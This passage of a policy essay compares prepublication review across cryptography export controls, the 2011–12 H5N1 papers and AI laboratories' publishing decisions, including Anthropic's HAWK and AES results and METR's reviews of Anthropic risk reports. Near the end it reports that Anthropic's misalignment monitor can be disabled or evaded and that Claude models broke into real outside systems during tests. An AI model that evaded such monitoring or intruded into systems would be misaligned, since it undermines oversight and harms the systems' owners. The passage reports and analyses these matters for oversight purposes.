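Neither fear came true in the first years. By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers, a respectable number for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA found a national security problem in two of them. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but does not describe the changes, so we cannot judge whether the agency was right to object. The small number of objections does suggest that its reviewers were selective.

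The agency remained unhappy. It worried that a journal might print a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, before the agency's reviewers had finished. Authors had strong reasons to like the system, because the journal did not pause its schedule for the agency's review and they had the final say.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly. A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, had already declared it a failure and called for legislation. The scheme depended on a single agency that understood the research and a small group of cryptographers who mostly knew one another. As companies hired cryptographers and research spread abroad, fewer authors had any reason to ask the NSA's opinion. AI research is already far larger and more international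 than cryptography was when the scheme began.

### Merkle's paper

In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Merkle, who by then worked at a Xerox research center in California. The paper described two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, which he had designed to run fast on ordinary computers. The official American cipher of the time, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), ran well only on special hardware. The paper also described Snefru, a hash function, which reduces a long file to a short fingerprint so that a user can check whether anyone has altered the file.

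The NSA asked Xerox, Merkle's employer, to restrict circulation of his paper on national security grounds, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989). Xerox told Merkle that he could not submit it to a journal. John Gilmore, a computer consultant and privacy campaigner in San Francisco, heard from Merkle that a division of Xerox did a lot of business with the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take that business elsewhere, though this account comes from one side of the dispute.

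Xerox had already handed out copies of Merkle's paper for several months without conditions, and Gilmore had one. On July 13, 1989, he posted the full text online, as he explained in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*. Merkle had not asked him to do this. Gilmore also offered printed copies for $10, so that the paper would count as published and fall outside the export rules. The online text went to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

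Publication soon helped people who might have used the ciphers. Within two years Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, had broken the standard forms of Snefru and Khafre with a method that the NSA had known about for at least fifteen years.

### What the agencies already knew

Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the ideas from outside researchers were new to the government, and that it had usually examined them some years earlier. Later disclosures support his claim in two important cases.

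James Ellis, of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what is essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a version of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The second case is differential cryptanalysis, the method that broke Merkle's designs. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the outputs differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up too often, and the attacker can use the pattern to find the key. The IBM team that designed DES knew the method by 1974 and chose the cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes, to resist it. The NSA asked the team not to explain these choices, and it complied. Biham and Shamir published the method in 1990, and Don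 Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed this account in 1994.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, Ellis | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years |
| The RSA method | 1973, Cocks | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
| Key exchange over an open line | 1974, Williamson | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |
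| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM | 1990, Biham and Shamir | 16 years |

Britain's secret discovery of public-key cryptography benefited almost nobody. GCHQ did little with it at first because the computers of the time were too slow to make it attractive. GCHQ shared the idea with the NSA, but there is little sign that either agency used it widely before it became public. The Americans who rediscovered it got the patents and the fame, and the companies that built products on their work also benefited.

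Differential cryptanalysis was a more valuable secret. DES protected the banks that used it against an attack they had never heard of. The NSA presumably also gained a way to break foreign ciphers whose designers didn't know the method, and the secrecy was meant to preserve that advantage. It hurt people who relied on other ciphers. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, turned out to be very weak against differential cryptanalysis, and its users could not have known.

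The secrecy also fed suspicion. In the 1989 paper, Merkle complained that the reasons behind the DES S-boxes were still secret and said they should be published. Many researchers suspected the NSA of hiding a trapdoor in the S-boxes, which were in fact stronger than they looked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* cleared the agency of tampering in 1978, and Inman called such allegations "totally false" the next year. But the NSA had weakened DES by getting its key shortened. According to the internal history, it pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which reduced the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of 256.

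Four gaps are too few for a reliable average, and officials chose which gaps to reveal. Still, they suggest that methods of attack stay secret longer than useful new tools. Many people were looking for a way to exchange keys, but few outsiders in the 1970s had the training, or a good enough cipher, to study advanced code-breaking.

### *Bernstein v. United States* and the rules of 2000

By the early 1990s export licences were the main remaining control. American companies could get quick approval to sell encryption software abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. Oddly, in 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook with the code for several ciphers printed in it, but refused to let him export the same code on a disk.

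Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, found another oddity in the rules, which controlled ciphers but generally not hash functions such as Merkle's Snefru. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him it was a munition and needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

In Bernstein's case, Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Bill Clinton had just moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, so she ruled again in 1997 and reached the same result on the new regulations. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited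 discretion, no firm deadline and no real supervision by the courts. Former officials made much the same complaints against the Pentagon and CIA twenty years later, but they lost because, unlike Bernstein, they had signed agreements.

Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. From January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a single technical review, and anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the government by email. The court sent the case back, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The Sixth Circuit did hold in a separate case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000),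 that the First Amendment protects source code. The United States then went more than two decades without comparable controls. In 2026 the NSA began considering new ones. Castro (2026) thinks they could be the most significant since the 1990s, as he writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

The attempts to stop people from publishing ideas largely failed. Hellman gave his talk, MIT received 7,000 requests for the report on RSA, and Merkle's paper probably reached more readers through Gilmore than it would have in a journal. Researchers in other countries never needed American permission. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. In October 2000 the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians to replace DES.

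Export controls on products, by contrast, made it hard for American software companies to sell strong encryption abroad, so their foreign customers often got 40-bit encryption. Some companies also sold the weak version in the United States to avoid maintaining two versions. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 ordinary computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Even the 56-bit key of DES was too short by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

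The controls caused only part of the delay between 1976 and 2000. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that "there was no demand" for strong encryption outside governments for years after it became available, and that much less foreign traffic was encrypted than he had feared. Demand rose sharply once people began shopping and banking on the web in the mid-1990s. The export rules probably held back strong encryption for about five years after that, mostly for ordinary customers, because foreign governments and determined criminals could get it elsewhere.

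The NSA presumably read some messages in those years that it would otherwise have missed, but it has not said how many. Inman has since changed his mind. After hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he had the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. The weak export ciphers also remained in use after the rules that required them ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers, including the one for the NSA's public website, still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

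## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 the US government tried to keep certain details out of two finished biology papers. The authors were civilian university scientists, and their work was unclassified. The government's main leverage over them was that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, had supported the experiments.

The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but seldom spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The results gave health officials a reason to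 prepare for a pandemic, but the papers also described how to make a virus that might start one.

### From Malta to publication

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his manuscript to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. That autumn both manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December the board recommended that the journals print the main findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the board objected to the methods sections. The government endorsed the board's advice and sent it to the authors and the journals, according to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in the journal *mBio*. But the board could only advise,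 so the journals were free to print everything.

On January 20, 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on their own experiments of this kind, according to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute. The moratorium lasted a year, until forty leading researchers declared it over in January 2013, according to *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. It covered only new experiments, so it did not affect the two papers.

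In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought the authors together with other flu specialists. The authors presented unpublished data, and the participants preferred to publish the full papers after a delay rather than parts of them quickly. The authors revised both manuscripts after the meeting.

The US government then asked its board to review the papers again. The members met behind closed doors on March 29 and 30, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that all 18 voting members favored publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications. The US health secretary accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June,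 between four and six months after the board had first advised against publishing them in full.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board favored publication unless a reader could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The first exception resembles the tests that Supreme Court justices proposed in the Pentagon Papers case.

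The 18 members read the same manuscript but reached opposite conclusions. The majority found Fouchier's data "not immediately enabling" because his altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority found the data "immediately and directly enabling" and thought the altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain they came from.

The members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that laboratories could watch for similar changes in wild viruses and choose better vaccine strains. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract people from more important ones. They also doubted that existing surveillance could catch a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

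Later evidence has not settled the argument. For *High Risk Research* (2026), Congress's auditors at GAO asked eight experts about research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven could not name an outbreak that had definitely come from such work, while the eighth blamed it for the COVID-19 pandemic. It is therefore hard to say whether the board's December advice was needlessly secretive or its March advice was a mistake that nobody has yet exploited.

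### Why redaction failed

The board originally planned for each paper to have a redacted version for everyone and a full version for people with a good reason to see it, such as those at laboratories monitoring bird flu in countries where the virus was circulating. Nobody had a system for choosing those people or sending them the text, and in March the board was still asking the government to build one. It said this raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues", but didn't name any laws.

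Export law was one difficulty. Details withheld from publication might have lost the exemption for fundamental research, so sending them to a laboratory in Egypt or Indonesia could have required a licence. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request unclassified federal records, was another difficulty. An agency that kept the full manuscripts to distribute would have needed a legal ground for refusing them to anyone else who requested them.

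Classifying the details would have protected them from information requests, but few flu specialists abroad could get a security clearance, and American officials could not enforce a classification marking in Rotterdam. That left officials few options between keeping the details fully secret and publishing them openly. The nuclear physicists of 1940 had circulated withheld papers privately, but their field was much smaller and they had no export rules to worry about.

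The attempt at secrecy also came late. By December the researchers' colleagues, the journals' editors and referees, and the board itself had had access to the manuscripts, and a conference audience had heard Fouchier's results. The board observed that both groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments. The two groups had themselves reached similar results at about the same time. Redaction might have stopped an unskilled reader from copying the work, but capable laboratories now knew that such experiments could succeed.

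The majority on the board also worried about foreign reactions. Preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing virus samples and data, and restricting the papers would have made the United States look as if it were keeping useful health information to itself. Indonesia had already stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007 in a dispute over who benefited from them.

### The Dutch export licence

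Fouchier also faced export controls at home. On March 7, 2012, the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The American debate had surprised the Dutch government. Slides on the case published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, describe the permit as "the only instrument available."

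Fouchier at first refused to apply. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April, after a meeting of international experts in The Hague.

Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the permit requirement in court on principle. The European rules exempted basic scientific research, but the government held that this work was applied. On September 20, 2013, the District Court of North Holland sided with the government, a decision that Fouchier said left him "stunned". The judges reasoned that publishing without a permit would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus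 needs export permit’* (2013).

In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The decision left Dutch virologists without an answer, much as the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases had left American writers. Fouchier might have got a clearer ruling by refusing to apply and facing prosecution, but few scientists would take that risk to clarify the law.

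The case also showed that papers with authors in several countries can fall under different export rules. The American rules depend mainly on whether scientists are free to publish, while the Dutch dispute was about whether the research was basic or applied. A paper may therefore need a licence in Rotterdam but not in Wisconsin, and its authors have to satisfy both governments. Many AI papers have authors in more than one country, and it is often unclear whether a new training method counts as basic research.

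### Moving review to the start

The board complained in 2012 that the problem had reached it too late, and it wanted funders to identify risky work early in a project instead of waiting for a manuscript. The government published such a policy on March 29, the day the board began its second meeting. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* describes the policy, which requires federal agencies to routinely review the risks of the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

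The government then tightened its rules several times. In the fall of 2014 it paused funding for experiments likely to make flu viruses and the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or easier to spread. People commonly call such experiments "gain-of-function" research. In 2017 the White House science office recommended that departments review the riskiest proposals before funding them, and the health department set up such a review. In 2023 GAO asked the health department to define its terms more consistently and to tell the public more about who did the reviewing, but by December 2025 the department had done neither.

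One weakness in these rules is that a review before funding depends on someone recognizing that a project needs it. In 2022, scientists at Boston University altered the COVID-19 virus and tested it on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission. The university and NIH evidently disagreed about whether the project needed review. The altered virus was less lethal to the mice than the original, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

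In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review.

Universities had prepared for the new policy when President Trump signed an executive order on May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to start. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also called for ending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH suspended projects that June. In September,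 Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy. One appeared on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that seeks or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban would probably cover Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments.

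Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still be funded if a single national review body first concludes that it does not meet the definition of the forbidden kind. The body should finish its review within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". Scientists and their universities must state in writing whether a proposal needs this review, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared not to need it. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A university or scientist that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

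The new system was not yet working in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said flagged projects would stay paused until NIH issued its own detailed requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue these requirements in one passage and 180 in another. The shorter deadline passed on November 17, and a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of policy changes still told researchers to watch for the guidance.

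According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even Lipsitch thought the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

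### Is it better to review research before it starts?

Review before funding has advantages over review before publication. The government is deciding how to spend its own money, so it does not need a court order or an argument for keeping a finished paper secret. A scientist whose proposal is rejected loses the proposal, whereas Fouchier stood to lose the publication of completed work. Early review can also prevent a laboratory accident, which editing a paper cannot do. That is probably reason enough to prefer early review for experiments that create a dangerous organism.

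But it has not been quicker. The H5N1 papers appeared within about six months of the board's first advice, while the projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 had been waiting for some 17 months by late November 2026. Much of that delay came from the change of policy, and a working review body might be much faster. A delayed paper already exists and can come out later, but a suspended project may lose its staff, and nobody can know what it would have found.

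That also makes mistakes harder to detect. A second official can reread a disputed manuscript, but reviewers of a proposal must guess the result. The NSA missed the threat in the proposal that led to RSA, and biologists are no better at predicting surprises. The 24-hour reporting rule is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the problem, but it does rely on scientists to report results that could cost them their funding.

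Funding rules also bind only those who take the funding, so the 2026 policy does not cover laboratories that receive no federal money. It leaves possible rules for them to a working group. The policy also does not forbid purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country or organization is involved. An AI company could therefore use its own money to train a model to design viruses without asking the review body. The policy would apply once someone sought a federal grant to make one of the viruses.

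Finished papers can still cause the same trouble as in 2011. The policy suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and it lets funders attach information-sharing conditions to grants. It does not create the controlled-access system the board asked for in 2012. An editor who receives an alarming paper from an approved project still has no official way to publish part of it and send the rest to the laboratories that need it.

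## How AI laboratories review their own research

An AI company that pays for its own research doesn't need a funding agency's permission to publish it, so the leading laboratories decide for themselves which papers and models to release. The best-known early attempt to limit a release for safety reasons came in 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and staged release

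OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, often for several fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. The company published a paper explaining how the model worked, but at first released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on November 5.

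OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with several universities. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text the models had generated, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's writing about 95% of the time. In November, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

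Outsiders had already rebuilt the model by then. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, released theirs on August 22. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000, and they used free computing credits from Google.

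The staged release therefore gained about six months before anyone could download a comparable model. The lack of misuse might mean that the delay prevented harm, or that the model was too weak to be of much use to a propagandist. The Cornell scores suggest that the last stage achieved little, because text from the version already public was almost as convincing.

OpenAI had withheld the model but not the paper, and many researchers seem to have approved of that distinction. In September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two top machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. Most (59%) supported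 prepublication review for work with "some chance of adverse impact".

That majority gives little reason to expect researchers to support review by the Pentagon. Respondents who worked in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, less than half the American public's rating. Scientific associations scored above 2. The survey is also a weak guide to opinion in 2026. Only 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted answered any of it, and people interested in AI policy may have been more likely to reply. It also took place three years before ChatGPT made unpublished research worth a lot of money.

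### Who approves a paper

AI laboratories have said more about their general approach to publishing than about who can stop a paper. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less over time, while sharing safety research would become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capability research, to avoid speeding up progress. Neither statement gave authors review deadlines or a right of appeal comparable to the Pentagon's.

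Google's review procedure became public in late 2020, after the company told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She lost her job in the dispute that followed. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that reviewers needed two weeks and that her group had given them one day. Among his complaints was the quality of the paper's literature review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", in which authors consulted its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least one case, a manager had asked authors to "strike a positive tone".

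Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has since become more guarded about publishing. The Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One of these sources said that the laboratory had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses.

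Some people at OpenAI have made similar complaints. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left in October 2024 and said that the limits on what he could publish had become too much. He had helped write several versions of the policy and thought some limits were reasonable. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research.

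These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous, and people who leave over a dispute are not a representative sample. Still, US officials are barred from classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment, and company managers are under no such rule. An employee whose paper is blocked to avoid embarrassment usually has nobody outside the company to appeal to.

### Two reasons for secrecy

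A company may withhold a result to keep its lead over competitors, or because the result would help someone do harm. OpenAI gave both reasons in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers could not tell how much each reason contributed to the decision.

Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy differ in who should receive a result and when. If Google DeepMind finds a cheaper way to train a model, it has a commercial reason to tell nobody, because it loses its advantage when OpenAI learns the method. If it finds a way to make ChatGPT reveal private data, it should tell OpenAI first. Secrecy about the weakness should also end soon after OpenAI has fixed it, whereas a trade secret can stay valuable for years. A six-month embargo on strategic papers therefore looks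 commercial. A company has the right to impose one, but it should not count as a safety measure merely because it slows the spread of capabilities.

### The HAWK and AES findings

Anthropic largely followed coordinated disclosure practice with two cryptographic results in mid-2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not generally available at the time, to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing.

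The more important one concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Browsers use digital signatures to check that they have reached a genuine website. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could forge most of today's signatures. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers for new schemes that would resist quantum attacks. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review and was in the third.

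HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker who could easily find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could use it against the scheme, but they did not know whether HAWK's grid had one that was easy to find. The model found one in about 60 hours of work. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

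The new attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The attack is still impractical against larger keys. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

The second finding concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects a large share of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The model sped up the best earlier attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack does not work on the full cipher, and even against the seven-round version an attacker would need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the victim's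 key, which is impossible in practice.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in their scheme in June, four to eight weeks before publication. It asked academics to check whether its attacks on HAWK and AES were correct, and sent advance copies to the US government and companies in the industry. It did not report any objections. The HAWK result was shared on NIST's public mailing list the day the findings came out. Anthropic then published full papers on both attacks, working code for the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's reasoning when it reached the key idea for the AES attack.

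Outsiders can easily check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. Checking the AES attack means working through the argument, because nobody can run the attack. The model took a week to produce it, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anthropic had further results, including an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. That attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic postponed releasing the details of these further results because it was still checking them, and said it planned to publish them.

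Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought much more of the HAWK result than of the AES one. He judged that HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard and had very likely lost it. He called the AES work a modest improvement on a 2013 attack, with a gain that is only theoretical and might shrink if anyone worked out every detail. He was also struck that the HAWK attack needed no new kind of mathematics, since the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had.

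If Green is right about the tools, secrecy would not have lasted long, because another group with a good model and $100,000 could probably have found the same symmetry. Secrecy would also have protected nobody, since no one was yet using HAWK, and it might have let a weak scheme become a standard. A government reviewer could have done real damage by blocking the paper, with no clear benefit.

But this was an easy case, because software companies had nothing to repair and NIST holds its competitions so that people will attack the candidates. Anthropic acknowledged this when it asked what researchers should do about a weakness in a cipher that people already rely on. That question became urgent within months, when laboratories found weaknesses and did not publish the details.

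### What outside reviewers saw in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. It has a conflict of interest in writing them, so it has let an outside group, METR, read more than the public can. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and assesses their risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other subjects, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. One safeguard is an automated monitor that checks for suspicious behavior when models work inside the company. Anthropic said publicly that the monitor did not cover all such work and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in a private version of the report, to keep them out of search engines and the text used to train future models. That is a good safety reason to withhold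 them, because a model that had read how the monitor fails might be able to evade it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

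So, in the reviewers' judgment, the cuts had made Anthropic look safer than it was. This could have happened without anyone intending it. The most dangerous details to publish about a safeguard are usually the ways it fails, so a company that removes them for sound reasons will tend to leave a flattering account. Government review could have the same effect. If an agency cut every working attack from a paper on a model's defenses, readers might well conclude that the defenses were strong.

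An outside reader can correct a misleading impression without revealing the details. METR told the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, which is what most people need to know, and a model in training would learn little from that statement. But Anthropic controlled this review too, and could have vetoed publication or cut any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues said that their conclusions did not change during the company's check. They had read only Anthropic's report, without the records behind it, so they could not have found a problem that its authors had missed or left out.

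METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared internal test scores, figures on training and computing power, and interviews with staff, according to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

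The reason for keeping this information private is partly commercial and partly about safety, as OpenAI's was in 2023. A rival could use the information to catch up, and anyone who fears a race to build more powerful models would also want it kept private. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it listed important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Military prepublication review has no equivalent notice, and adding one would take little effort.

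In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private estimate was just below two, and it wrote in its private report that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close the company might be to a twofold speed-up. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

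Outside review has also caught ordinary mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" in its February risk report. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set included a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a test. The company had disclosed the other three on July 30. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might have missed it for longer if it had not had to hand over the files to METR.

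Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough for this job. METR itself has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The arrangement is weaker than bank supervision, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

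METR's record in 2026 is better than one would expect from that criticism, because it repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But it could do so only because Anthropic gave it access. A company with worse results could refuse access, or grant it and then veto the review. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report on research speed. A less drastic law could require each leading laboratory to admit an outside reviewer and let that reviewer disclose, without the company's consent, whether the withheld evidence made the risk look smaller or larger.

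## Export controls and government previews of AI models in 2026

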